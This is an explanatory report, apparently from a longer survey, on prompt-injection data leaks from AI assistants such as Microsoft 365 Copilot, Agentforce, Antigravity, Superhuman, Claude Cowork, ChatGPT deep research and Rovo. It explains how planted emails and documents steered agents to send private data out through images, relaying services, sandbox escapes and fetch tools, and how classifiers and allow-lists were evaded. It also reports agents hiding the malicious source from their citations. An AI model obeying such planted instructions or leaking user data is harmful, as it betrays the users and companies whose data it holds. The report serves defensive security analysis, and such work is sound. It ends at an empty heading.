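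The London link and the link PromptArmor got from Slack AI are therefore similar in form. Each leads to an outside site and contains something the assistant knows about the user. They differ in whether the user would want that site to have the information, which software can't determine from the address.

OpenAI lets most links work normally and asks the user to approve the information in some others. It decides which ones partly from what its own scans of the web have found. This is closer to real consent than a click alone because the user approves the data as well as the destination, but it only helps if people read the prompt. Some sites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and ChatGPT asks for confirmation of every link to those sites. It therefore interrupts users even when the site is honest and the link contains nothing private.

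## Microsoft 365 Copilot: repeated leaks from one product

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email, calendars, chats and files. Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published three sets of attacks, called EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak, that made it leak this material. Defences are easier to compare across this series than across the products in the previous sections, which differ in many ways. Here the vendor and the assistant stay the same, while Microsoft repairs old flaws and adds new features.

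Only people inside the organisation can use Copilot, and it can open anything the employee using it can open. But an attacker doesn't need an account, because Copilot reads the employee's mailbox and anyone can send email to it.

### Microsoft's layers of defence

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail whatever the model does. It prefers deterministic defences, but describes detecting planted instructions deterministically as an unsolved research problem.

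Its main input-side defences are therefore probabilistic. One, called Spotlighting, marks outside text before the model reads it, for example by putting a special character between the words, and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text. Another is a classifier, a program that Microsoft trains on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating. Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection a "cross-prompt injection attack", or XPIA, so researchers call Copilot's version the XPIA classifier. Microsoft's product documentation says that such classifiers work at multiple layers. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* warns that probabilistic defences occasionally block legitimate actions.

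Microsoft says it tries to design its products so that a successful injection does no harm, rather than relying on stopping every injection. Operating systems similarly contain protections that keep a memory bug from becoming a usable attack. Copilot's output-side defences included a filter that removed links to outside sites and a content security policy that restricted images. Microsoft also says that when someone reports a flaw, it looks for variants and protects against the whole class.

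A company can label sensitive files and prevent Copilot from summarising them. This protects the files even from a manipulated assistant, but people entitled to read them can't get summaries either.

### EchoLeak and the relay through Teams

Aim Labs, the research department of Aim Security, reported the EchoLeak flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the first repairs to April and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

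Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the attack began with an ordinary-looking email, which the employee never had to open. Its instructions took effect when the employee asked Copilot a work question and the search retrieved the email. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote a long email that touched on many common workplace topics.

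The email got past the XPIA classifier because it appeared to address its human recipient and never mentioned an AI system. Much business email asks people to find, collect or send something, so the wording did little to distinguish this email from ordinary ones. Ravia adds that training a good classifier requires many realistic examples of attacks, which are scarce.

Copilot's filter for outside links should then have stopped the leak, but it did not recognise every way of writing a link in Markdown. A link in a notation it missed stayed in the answer with private data in its address, which gave Aim Labs a one-click leak. The filter also missed images in that notation. An image would have made the leak zero-click, but the content security policy blocked the attacker's server.

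The policy that Ravia reproduces has 29 entries, compared with four hosts in Microsoft's 2023 policy for Bing Chat. One entry covered a Teams service that fetches web content from an address it receives. The browser requested the picture from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address. The researchers had already found a similar relay in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but that one worked only if the employee accepted an invitation from the attacker.

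Copilot normally cites its sources, but the email caused it to leave that email out of the citations. Reddy and Gujral observe that the employee would have seen what looked like a broken link or picture, and nothing would have connected it to an outsider's message.

Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from an untrusted source directs the model to private data that the source has no right to see. Ravia argues that defences should look for these violations instead of relying on general signs of malicious wording. Aim had built a commercial guardrail on this idea and so had a reason to promote it, but the idea does follow from what happened, because the email contained hardly anything suspicious until Copilot combined it with the company's documents.

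Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* relayed the researchers' claim that EchoLeak was the first zero-click AI vulnerability discovered. That claim is too broad, since images had already leaked data from Bing Chat without a click in 2023. Ravia also makes the narrower, more defensible claim that in earlier attacks, either the user had to direct the chatbot to a malicious page or document, or the attacker could steal only limited kinds of data.

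Reddy and Gujral write that the repair made Copilot remove embedded images, and any links written in the overlooked notation, from incoming outside content. They also mention reports of a new option to keep Copilot from using outside communications in some contexts, but acknowledge that this restriction might make it ignore relevant information.

### SearchLeak and the safeguard that came too late

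A year later, on 15 June 2026, the security company Varonis published a one-click attack on the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft had catalogued the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 and fixed it earlier that month, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) showed that an attacker could put instructions for Copilot in a link. Like many search pages, Copilot's took the user's search terms from a URL parameter, but Copilot also treated them as instructions. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot carried out the attacker's request with the employee's permissions. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so security tools that check for dangerous addresses had no basis for blocking it.

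This entry route bypassed any check on incoming documents, because the text took the place of the employee's own question. Varonis had first used it in Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot, and was surprised that it also worked on the enterprise version, which supposedly had additional guardrails. (Varonis' CoSnitch, another one-click attack, appears to affect only the consumer version, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data*.)

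Companies have used the same kind of entry for marketing. Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. The prompts instructed the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. These companies wanted favourable recommendations, not private data, but their buttons show that the technique works well enough outside a laboratory for businesses to try it.

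Microsoft's output-side defence against images in Copilot's answers was to wrap the answer in formatting that makes a browser display code as plain text. However, Copilot shows an answer while still writing it, and the wrapping came only at the end. By then the browser had already processed the image code and requested the picture. This is a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two events happens first.

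The request still had to satisfy the content security policy, which allowed images from Bing. Bing has a feature that fetches a picture from an address the user supplies and searches the web for similar ones. In Varonis' demonstration, the browser contacted Bing, and Bing then contacted the researchers' server at an address containing the subject line of an email. Subject lines can be sensitive because services often put login codes in them.

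The attack depended on every part of this chain. If Copilot had treated the parameter only as search terms, the image code would not have appeared. Earlier wrapping would have kept the browser from requesting the image, and a policy that did not allow Bing would have blocked the request. Varonis recommends making each piece of an answer safe before the browser displays it. Microsoft could also have held back the whole answer until the wrapping was in place, but users would have had to wait longer for it. Varonis reports that Microsoft fixed the vulnerability but does not say which of the weaknesses it repaired.

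### ReLeak's three output channels

Cato Networks acquired Aim Security in September 2025, and Aim Labs became Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026, the lab published its second set of attacks on Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as three zero-click chains, one year after EchoLeak. Cato had reported them to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August.

Like EchoLeak, all three chains began with an email that the employee didn't need to open. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot would not carry out direct commands, but that instructions resembling legitimate requests could trick it. According to Faisal's *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (2026), the XPIA protections blocked none of the chains.

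Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that Cato's researchers directed AI agents to write test scenarios, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next tests. An attacker could presumably automate repeated attempts in the same way.

In the attack chain CVE-2026-124115, Copilot put private data into the address of a Markdown image. The browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing's servers passed the data on to an outside server. Antipov notes the similarity to SearchLeak, which also used Bing but required a click. Microsoft fixed this chain on 15 November, five months after Varonis published SearchLeak.

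**A link inside a generated file.** Copilot can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files and save them in the company's online storage, OneDrive or SharePoint. In CVE-2026-124132, it saved a file containing a link with private data in its address. Microsoft's servers requested the link while processing the file in the background, between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file.

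The delay makes such a leak hard for the employee to notice or stop, because closing the chat has no effect. The browser's content security policy doesn't help either, as with Slack's link previews, but a link in Slack at least appeared in a conversation. Microsoft fixed the file chain on 11 November.

**Code in a sandbox.** Copilot can write and run Python programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything else. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox allows no inbound or outbound network traffic, which prevents exfiltration. In CVE-2026-78501, Cato's researchers got around the isolation and had a program send private data directly to an outside server, without relaying it through an image or a Microsoft service.

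Microsoft fixed this chain first, on 17 September. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code feature, but Antipov writes that nobody has confirmed they were vulnerable. Knight reports in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (2026) that researchers at Rubrik Zero Labs also broke out of Copilot's sandbox, using a single Word document.

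| Leak | How the data left | Checks that failed | Reported | Microsoft's fix | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Image relayed by Teams | XPIA classifier; link filter; content security policy | January 2025 | May 2025; also strips the overlooked link notation from outside content | 9.3 |
| SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) | Image relayed by Bing | Handling of the search parameter; wrapping of the answer; content security policy | Not published | Early June 2026; details not published | 6.5 or 7.5 |
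| ReLeak, image (CVE-2026-124115) | Image relayed by Bing | XPIA classifier; limits on images | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026, on Microsoft's servers | Not confirmed |
| ReLeak, file (CVE-2026-124132) | Link in a generated file, requested by Microsoft's servers | XPIA classifier; handling of links in stored files | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026, on Microsoft's servers | Not confirmed |
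| ReLeak, code (CVE-2026-78501) | Direct request from the sandbox | XPIA classifier; network isolation | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026, on Microsoft's servers | 8.6 |

### Severity and known harm

The scores in the table use the CVSS scale, where 9.0 and above is critical. Servtep's *M365 Copilot Zero-Click Prompt Injection (EchoLeak)* gives EchoLeak 9.3. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored SearchLeak 6.5 (medium) because the user had to click. The US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5 (high), assuming the attack needed no user action. Microsoft's score fits Varonis' description better on whether the user had to act.

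Varonis nevertheless writes that Microsoft gave SearchLeak a maximum severity of "critical", which TechRadar reports as 10 out of 10. Most likely, Microsoft assigns its severity label separately from the CVSS score, and TechRadar mistook the label for a number. Separate ratings would also explain why Microsoft, according to Faisal, rated ReLeak's code chain critical although its CVSS score of 8.6 is only high. Antipov adds that this score was originally 7.4, but could not confirm the scores for the other two ReLeak chains. Two of the three catalogue entries were still only reserved numbers when Faisal wrote about them.

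No one has reported criminals using any of these attacks. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected by EchoLeak, and Cato knew of no victims or real attacks when it published ReLeak. Varonis describes a demonstration and names no victims. Microsoft can look for past leaks much more easily than its customers can, because in all five chains its own servers, including those that run the code sandbox, made the final request to the outsider. A company monitoring its employees' browsers would have seen requests to Teams or Bing, or nothing.

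### What the classifier's failures show

Malicious email got past the classifier in EchoLeak and in all three ReLeak chains. SearchLeak did not test the classifier on incoming email, so it is not quite accurate to say that the classifier failed every time and that Microsoft should therefore defend the outputs.

We can't infer from those four cases how often the classifier fails, because the emails it blocks don't get CVE numbers. Data leaks only if both the input-side and the output-side defences fail, so every published leak includes a failure of each, and a tally of the disclosures would make both look equally bad. Copilot refused some of Cato's attempts, which suggests that its input-side defences do make an attack harder.

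On the output side, a filter didn't recognise one way of writing links, a safeguard took effect too late, and two Microsoft services passed on requests for strangers. An engineer can describe each of these faults precisely, fix it and test whether it has come back. The classifier's fault is much vaguer. It missed instructions that read like an ordinary request to an employee in January 2025, and ones that read like legitimate requests in the summer of 2026. About eighteen months of updates had not removed this weakness, and it is hard to see how they could, since a classifier that blocked every email asking for information would make Copilot useless for office work.

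Rehberger, who has found other leaks in Copilot, reaches a similar conclusion in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. He argues that Microsoft can realistically restrict only one of Willison's three capabilities, external communication. Microsoft's own strategy, which assumes that some injections will succeed, is consistent with that argument.

But a deterministic output-side defence can still let data out. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the browser followed the content security policy and contacted only permitted sites, but the policy did not control what those sites did next. Calling such a defence deterministic is correct, though customers could take it to mean that data can't leave, when the guarantee covers only the browser's own request.

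Rehberger found a further problem with relying on this policy, because its list of permitted sites varied between Word, Excel, SharePoint and the other applications that include Copilot. Some entries contained what looked like individual Microsoft employees' usernames, which suggested to him that nobody was controlling the list tightly.

### Whether Microsoft can close the outputs for good

A more pessimistic reading is that each new feature gives Copilot another output channel, so the work of closing them will never end. Faisal interprets ReLeak this way, and Antipov writes that Copilot's new abilities to act have increased the number of possible leaks. The file and code chains support this reading, because an assistant that can only write text in a chat window can't leak data through a PDF or a Python program.

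In the autumn of 2025, between EchoLeak and SearchLeak, Rehberger noticed that Copilot could now display a small web page inside the chat. Microsoft had removed images from these pages because they could leak data, but the pages could still load fonts, and Copilot's rules for fonts were looser than its rules for images. A shared Word document could therefore make Copilot find an email and send its contents to Rehberger's server in a request for a font. Rehberger reported the flaw (CVE-2026-24299) on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 5 March 2026.

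Copilot had also gained a memory that carries information from one conversation to the next. Rehberger planted an instruction in it that made Copilot leak secrets the user mentioned in later conversations. Memory lets one successful injection exploit an output channel repeatedly, although it is not an output channel itself. Microsoft reported a fix in December 2025. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) describes how the company now uses classifiers to remove malicious text before Copilot stores a memory, and also checks for actions that don't match the user's task.

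The Bing chain, however, doesn't fit this reading, because a known channel had stayed open and no new feature is needed to explain it. Bing was on Microsoft's list of permitted image sites when Aim Labs examined the list for EchoLeak, and it had been on the 2023 list for Bing Chat. In June 2026 Varonis published exactly how Bing could relay data and advised companies to review any permitted site that fetches addresses for its users. Cato reported another leak through Bing within about two months. The two teams may have used different Bing functions, so this doesn't prove that Microsoft's first repair failed. But the later leak is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement that it protects against variants of the flaws it learns about.

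Faisal quotes Cato's verdict that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products for AI systems, so it benefits if customers doubt Microsoft's protections. Its complaint is fair for the classifier and Bing, but less so for the link filter and the Teams relay, which do not appear in any of the ReLeak chains.

Microsoft can still control the outputs as the number of features grows. It decides when to release a feature, and it can check beforehand whether the feature or any program that handles its results will contact an outside address. Checking those other programs matters because, in the file chain, someone who tested only the chat window would have found nothing wrong. Another Microsoft system sent the request minutes later.

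Some of these channels can also be closed with little loss to users. Cutting off the code sandbox's network connection takes nothing from them, since Microsoft had always told them it had none. If background programs stop requesting links in files that Copilot wrote, users might lose a preview or an automatic check of the link, but they still have the file. Removing Bing from the permitted image sites would affect users more, because some answers would lose their pictures. Microsoft might avoid that by blocking only the Bing functions that fetch an address supplied by someone else.

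Restricting what Copilot reads can make it much less useful. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026) compares two measures available to companies by August 2026. Microsoft's email security product can block messages containing injections before they reach the mailbox. This leaves legitimate mail available to Copilot but again depends on recognising the attack. A company can instead set a rule that prevents Copilot from using any email from outside the organisation, including messages that have already arrived.

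Such a rule only has to check where an email came from, not what it means. It would probably have stopped EchoLeak and all three ReLeak chains at the start, though not SearchLeak, whose instructions came in a link. But many employees would lose Copilot's help with the messages where they need it most. A salesperson could no longer ask what a customer had agreed to, and a buyer could no longer get a summary of suppliers' offers.

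## Approved websites that outsiders can also use

An allow-list protects private data only if requests to the approved sites are harmless. In the Copilot leaks, the approved sites Teams and Bing forwarded the data to an attacker's server. Between September 2025 and January 2026, researchers reported leaks from four other products with allow-lists, in which the attacker could read the data at the approved site itself.

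The four are Salesforce Agentforce, which works with a company's customer records; Google's coding tool Antigravity; the email program Superhuman; and Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday office work. In each case, data leaked through a site that was on the approved list by domain name. A domain name such as google.com shows who runs a site, but to prevent exfiltration, a vendor has to know who can read the data sent there, which is often a much larger group.

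### A domain that Salesforce let lapse

Companies use Salesforce to keep track of customers and prospective customers (leads). Its Web-to-Lead feature copies whatever a visitor types into a form on a company's website into the company's records, so an attacker needs no account to put text where Agentforce will read it. The security company Noma used such a form for an attack it named ForcedLeak. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025), a repost of Noma's disclosure, explains that the form's description field accepts 42,000 characters. The planted instructions stayed in the database until an employee asked Agentforce to answer the lead's questions and draft a reply. The agent then looked up the email addresses of the company's leads and put them in an image's URL.

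Salesforce's content security policy should have kept the browser from requesting that image. It permitted images from 22 domains, 19 of which had names associated with Salesforce or its subsidiary Slack. But Salesforce had let the registration of one of them expire. Noma bought the domain for $5, and browsers displaying Agentforce still allowed images from it. The policy relied on domains keeping the same owners, but a registration lapses unless the owner renews it, and a browser that compares only names can't detect a new owner.

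Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and published its findings on 25 September, rating the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity. By then Salesforce had recovered the domain and begun enforcing a separate allow-list, called Trusted URLs, for its agents' output. Salesforce said the aim was to ensure that "no malicious links are called or generated" through prompt injection (The Hacker News, 2025). According to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*, enforcement started on 8 September, and administrators had to list every outside domain their agents needed or face disruption.

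Salesforce did more than repair the old policy. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that Agentforce's chat now replaces any unlisted address with a placeholder before the answer appears. The rule applies to links as well as images, so it also prevents one-click leaks to unlisted sites. But it covers only the chat inside Salesforce's web app, and PromptArmor notes that an agent's tools need other defences, such as human approval. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* record that in August 2025 the company began requiring confirmation for actions such as cancelling an order or resetting a password, and warned customers that agents would interrupt them more often.

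Recovering the expired domain would not have been enough, because the old policy also permitted every address under amazonaws.com, a domain that Amazon's cloud customers share. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) warns against such wildcards, which cover everything under a domain, because an attacker can become a customer too. Amazon's ownership of the domain therefore gave no assurance about who would receive the data.

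### Sites that keep what strangers send them

Some websites, such as webhook.site, let anyone create an address and see any requests sent to it, which is useful for testing software. In November 2025, PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* reported that Google had included webhook.site in the default allow-list for Antigravity's browser agent, the part of the tool that opens web pages.

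In PromptArmor's demonstration, a developer gave Antigravity an online guide to follow that contained planted instructions. The agent collected pieces of the developer's code and stored credentials, put them in a web address on the logging site, and opened that address. A default setting stopped the agent's file-reading tool from opening the credentials file, but the agent read the file with a terminal command instead.

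Google's *Allowlist / Denylist* describes two layers of protection for the browser. Google's servers check each site against a list of dangerous ones, and a file on the user's computer lists the addresses the user explicitly trusts. A request logger passes the first check because it isn't malicious. It should never have been on the second list, because it is designed to show requests to whoever created the address.

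Google already warned people about data exfiltration when they first opened Antigravity. PromptArmor took this as evidence that Google knew of the problem, so it published without reporting it privately first. Analytics Insight's *Google's Antigravity Faces Security Warnings Within 24 Hours of Launch* reports that Google acknowledged exfiltration as a known issue and promised public updates while it rolled out fixes. Agentpedia says the logging site was still on the default list in March 2026, but it is an unofficial guide and therefore weak evidence.

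A warning is an especially weak remedy for Antigravity, because the product encourages developers to run several agents at once in the background and its recommended settings let the agent decide when to ask for a review. Removing the logging site from the approved list would cause little inconvenience, since the few developers who need it could add their own address. But that would not make Antigravity safe. PromptArmor found three more leaks that worked without the browser tools, and the leak that Odson and Morris published in June 2026 used an image in the chat.

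Superhuman's mistake was easier to make, because its content security policy allowed images from docs.google.com, which most people know as the home of Google's word processor. The domain also hosts Google Forms, a survey tool. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* showed that a planted email could make the assistant write an image whose address was a completed response to the attacker's survey, with the contents of the user's emails as the answers. The browser submitted the response when it tried to load the image.

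The leak was zero-click, and a single answer could give away several emails in full, or parts of more than 40. Willison (2026) traces it to the image rule combined with a form that stores data sent in a GET request, the kind a browser ordinarily makes to fetch a page or picture. Superhuman's policy allowed pictures from Google, but requesting a picture also sent data to Google. Chrome for Developers' *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026) acknowledges that a content security policy is good at controlling what a page loads but harder to use for restricting where the page communicates.

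Superhuman received the report on the night of Friday, 5 December 2025. It switched off the vulnerable features on Monday and released a first repair on Tuesday. It patched further products by 18 December and addressed a second batch of findings before PromptArmor published on 12 January. PromptArmor rated this among the best responses it had seen to an AI vulnerability. Users briefly lost some features, but this seems justified because the vulnerability could have let a stranger read their legal and medical email.

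PromptArmor also found that, before the repairs, the assistant in Superhuman Mail could open any web address to look something up, so an attacker could bypass the image policy however good its list of approved sites was. Superhuman Go, a related product that reads web pages and connected accounts, displayed an image from the researchers' own domain.

A few months later, PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* described the same Google Forms attack against OpenAI's Codex, which had grown from a coding tool into a general agent that could sort a user's email. PromptArmor reported it on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by publication a month later. The disclosure does not mention an allow-list, so Codex may have accepted the Google Forms address for some other reason.

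Approving Google's document domain is a natural mistake, so it is likely to recur. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells administrators who connect outside sources such as Google Drive to add those sources to the trusted list, and gives docs.google.com as its example. An administrator who follows the example approves Google's forms along with its documents. As a partial safeguard, PromptArmor suggests trusting a site for links but not for images, unless images from it are needed, so that a leak would at least require a click.

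### Accounts that an attacker can also open

Claude Cowork runs programs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the user's, and Anthropic restricts which sites those programs can contact. Willison (2026) describes the restriction as protection against prompt injection attacks that steal data. One permitted site was Anthropic's API, the service through which programs use Claude.

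Anyone can open an Anthropic account, so an attacker can receive data sent to Anthropic's domain, even though Claude users have good reason to trust the company itself. Each API request includes a key that identifies the customer's account. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the planted instructions supplied the attacker's key, so Cowork uploaded the user's file to the attacker's account. The file was a loan estimate containing financial figures and partial social security numbers, and Cowork never asked for approval.

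Rehberger had found this route three months earlier in Claude's chat product, before Cowork existed. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* reports that Anthropic's API was first on the list of approved domains, even though the default network setting was called "Package managers only", which suggests that programs could do little except download software. The API's file service accepted up to 30 megabytes at a time, enough for thousands of pages of text and far more than an image address can hold.

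Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour on 25 October 2025, classifying it as a model safety issue outside the scope of its bug-reporting programme. Five days later it said the report was in scope and blamed a problem in its process. Cowork launched in January with the weakness unfixed, and PromptArmor published its demonstration two days later. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine. A personal blog post, Rentier Digital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, says a partial patch followed in mid-February.

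Training made these attacks harder. Claude refused many of Rehberger's attempts and seemed more likely to refuse when a key was visible. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for its main demonstration, but a separate test also succeeded against Opus 4.5, which was better at resisting injections. Anthropic also advised users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork and watch for suspicious actions. This advice is hard to follow for people who bought the product to organise their files, most of whom have never seen an API request.

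Rehberger proposed that the virtual machine should allow connections only to the logged-in user's account. This would barely affect ordinary users, who rarely need to upload files to someone else's Anthropic account. Anthropic is also well placed to do this, since it runs both the virtual machine and the service it connects to.

The same fix is harder for other companies' sites. Coding agents need GitHub, where programmers publish code, and npm, a public collection of ready-made software components. PromptArmor's guide to allow-lists warns that planted instructions can make an agent upload private data to either one, because both accept contributions from the public. To allow only the user's own GitHub account, an AI vendor would have to inspect each request to see which account it used. Blocking everything except downloads would be simpler, but it would not have stopped the Google Forms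 leak, which also looked like a download.

Cowork's list of approved websites also covers less than a user might expect. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, Cowork's web search and page-fetching tool bypass the network restrictions entirely. Anthropic documents this, but it is easy to miss.

### What tighter rules would have prevented

The attacker needed something different in each case to read the data. In ForcedLeak, the attacker had to own a domain. With Antigravity and Superhuman, the attacker needed a page on a site that someone else owned. With Cowork, the attacker needed only a key, because the site and the upload address were the same ones an honest user would have used. A list of domain names can, at best, prevent the first kind of attack.

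Redirects are another weakness of such lists, and they are OpenAI's reason for not relying on trusted sites, although none of these four leaks used one. When a site redirects the browser, the browser makes the second request itself, so it can check the new address against the list. But if a service like Bing fetches the second address on its own servers, the browser can't check it.

Chrome now offers website owners a stricter control called Connection Allowlists. A site gives the browser patterns for full web addresses, and the browser blocks every other connection, including redirects to unlisted addresses. Google announced a public trial in April 2026, and Chrome for Developers (2026) lists the feature among the highlights of Chrome 152, released in August. Report URI, which sells monitoring for the feature, points out in *Connection Allowlist* that a site can now permit one path and refuse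 another on the same host. So far, only Chrome and browsers built on the same code support the feature.

The table compares this kind of rule with two others. Its answers are inferences from how each leak worked, since nobody has rerun the attacks under the tighter rules.

| Product | False assumption | Would listing full addresses have stopped it? | Would fixing the account have stopped it? | Would regular review have stopped it? |
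|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentforce | Salesforce still owned the domain | Only if no part of the address could vary | No, the attacker owned the whole site | Yes, a check of registrations was enough |
| Antigravity | A respectable developer tool is a safe recipient | Yes, if the list held only the developer's own logging address | Yes, if the logging site tied addresses to accounts | Yes, the site's purpose is obvious |
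| Superhuman | Loading a picture only fetches data | Yes, if the list left out forms | Hardly, because the address doesn't show who owns a form | Only if the reviewer knew how forms work |
| Claude Cowork | Data sent to Anthropic stays with the user | Partly, by blocking the upload address | Yes | Yes, after Rehberger's report |

Listing full addresses instead of whole domains helps less when an approved domain has expired, because the new owner controls every page on it. Data can still leave if the list permits any parameter after the approved address. For Cowork, blocking the upload address would have stopped the transfer of whole files, but it would have left the API's chat function available, which Rehberger had first considered using to send data.

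Regular review is the easiest of the three rules to follow, at least for ownership. A program can check daily whether a company's approved domains are about to expire, without disrupting users. Reviewing what a site does is harder, because Google can add a service to an approved domain at any time and doesn't have to tell Superhuman. PromptArmor's guide therefore recommends asking whether outsiders can create monitored addresses on a site, submit material to a place they control, or use their own keys there, though few large sites would pass all three tests.

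### What narrower lists cost users

How inconvenient a narrow list is depends on how predictable the work is. In *Cursor 2.5*, a discussion on the coding tool Cursor's forum, a developer writes that most projects need only npm and a couple of other services, so a strict list for each project makes sense. Such a list would take a few minutes to write, but it would still include npm, so it would reduce the number of possible leaks without ruling them out.

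Browsing is much less predictable. In *Browser Allow List not available*, an Antigravity user describes having added hundreds of addresses one at a time and looks for a way to add them in bulk. Someone researching an unfamiliar subject can't list the useful pages in advance, and a list of full addresses would need a new entry for almost every page rather than for every site. Adding a wildcard is the easiest way to reduce that work, but it brings back the original problem.

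Asking users to approve each new site avoids the long list of approved sites but constantly interrupts them. When a Cursor user raised this in *Web lookups now require authorization per site?*, the reply suggested a setting that runs all browser actions without asking, but warned that the agent could then visit any site and send data without confirmation.

A list can also break features that its author didn't think of as outside connections. Chrome for Developers' *FedCM* (2026) warns that a strict Connection Allowlist may prevent people from signing in to a site with another company's account, unless the site's owner adds that company's addresses to the list. Chrome provides a trial mode that reports what a list would block, without blocking anything. The owner can use it to find forgotten services before the list breaks them for customers, but each service added back to the list needs the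 same check on who can read the data sent to it.

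## Web addresses the assistant may fetch: the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

Many assistants can open web pages with a program usually called a fetch tool. The model supplies an address, and the tool requests the page and copies its text into the context window. If planted instructions can influence the address, the tool is an output channel, even in an assistant that never displays images or links. OpenAI and Anthropic now restrict which exact addresses their tools may open, which is stricter than approving whole sites. OpenAI tightened its rule after a leak from ChatGPT in 2025.

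### ShadowLeak and the view from outside

ChatGPT's deep research mode, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, reads sources for 5 to 30 minutes and then writes a report. Users can also connect it to Gmail to let it read their email. In September 2025, *ShadowLeak*, a disclosure by the security company Radware, showed that one planted email could make deep research leak other messages.

In the demonstration, the user asked for research on that day's emails about a new employee. The agent read a genuine message from the personnel department and the planted one. It then opened a URL that pointed to the researchers' server and contained the employee's name and home address. The agent didn't ask for confirmation, and nothing about the web request appeared on the screen.

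In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers made the first request, not the user's browser as in EchoLeak and the other image leaks. The user's company therefore could not check the request with its web gateway, the monitoring software on its laptops or the browser's content security policy. Radware's advisory, also titled *ShadowLeak* (2025), adds that the company's own list of permitted addresses would not have helped, because the data never crossed its network.

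At the time, ChatGPT checked the addresses of images, which partly closed that output channel. Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses that the research agent could open, and these could carry the same data.

The model's training offered some protection. The agent refused the researchers' first attempts, and it searched online for suspicious addresses instead of opening them. It also resisted putting personal details into an address. It complied when the researchers supplied a pretext for encoding the details first, so the software that made the request received only a harmless-looking string. The final version of the attack worked every time in repeated tests. A filter that looks for private data in outgoing addresses would have to recognise it in any form a language model can write, which seems hopeless.

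Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and acknowledged it on 3 September. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT Deep Research zero-click vulnerability fixed by OpenAI* (2025) says the fix came before anyone had detected real abuse. This is only mildly reassuring, because no one but OpenAI was in a position to look for abuse.

Radware recommends monitoring an agent continuously and blocking actions that don't fit what the user asked for. At the time, it was recruiting testers for a product to protect agents. The advice is sensible, but a customer can follow it only if the agent's vendor supplies a record of what the agent did.

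### Atlassian Rovo and the setting that left the tool on

Turning off web search may not stop an assistant from leaking data. Atlassian's assistant Rovo works across Jira, where teams track tasks, and Confluence, where they keep documents. Administrators can disable web search in Rovo for their whole organisation, but PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* found that data still leaked even when it was disabled.

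In PromptArmor's test, a user uploaded a guide containing hidden instructions and asked Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo added the contents of tickets and documents to a web address on the researchers' site and opened it without asking for approval. Its fetch tool had no protection against addresses the model had composed. The administrator's setting removed the web search tool but not the tool that opens the results. A user who returned to the chat later would have seen sensible suggestions for the tickets and no sign of the leak.

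PromptArmor reported the vulnerability in Rovo to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian assigned a case number and thanked the researchers, but sent nothing more despite several follow-ups over more than two months, and Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. Rovo also displayed Markdown images, so removing the fetch tool would have left a second output channel open.

This remedy is probably among the least disruptive in these cases, because an organisation that has turned off web search has already given up most of what the fetch tool is for. The setting probably made matters worse for some customers by giving them reason to think they had dealt with the risk.

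### OpenAI's Safe Url rule

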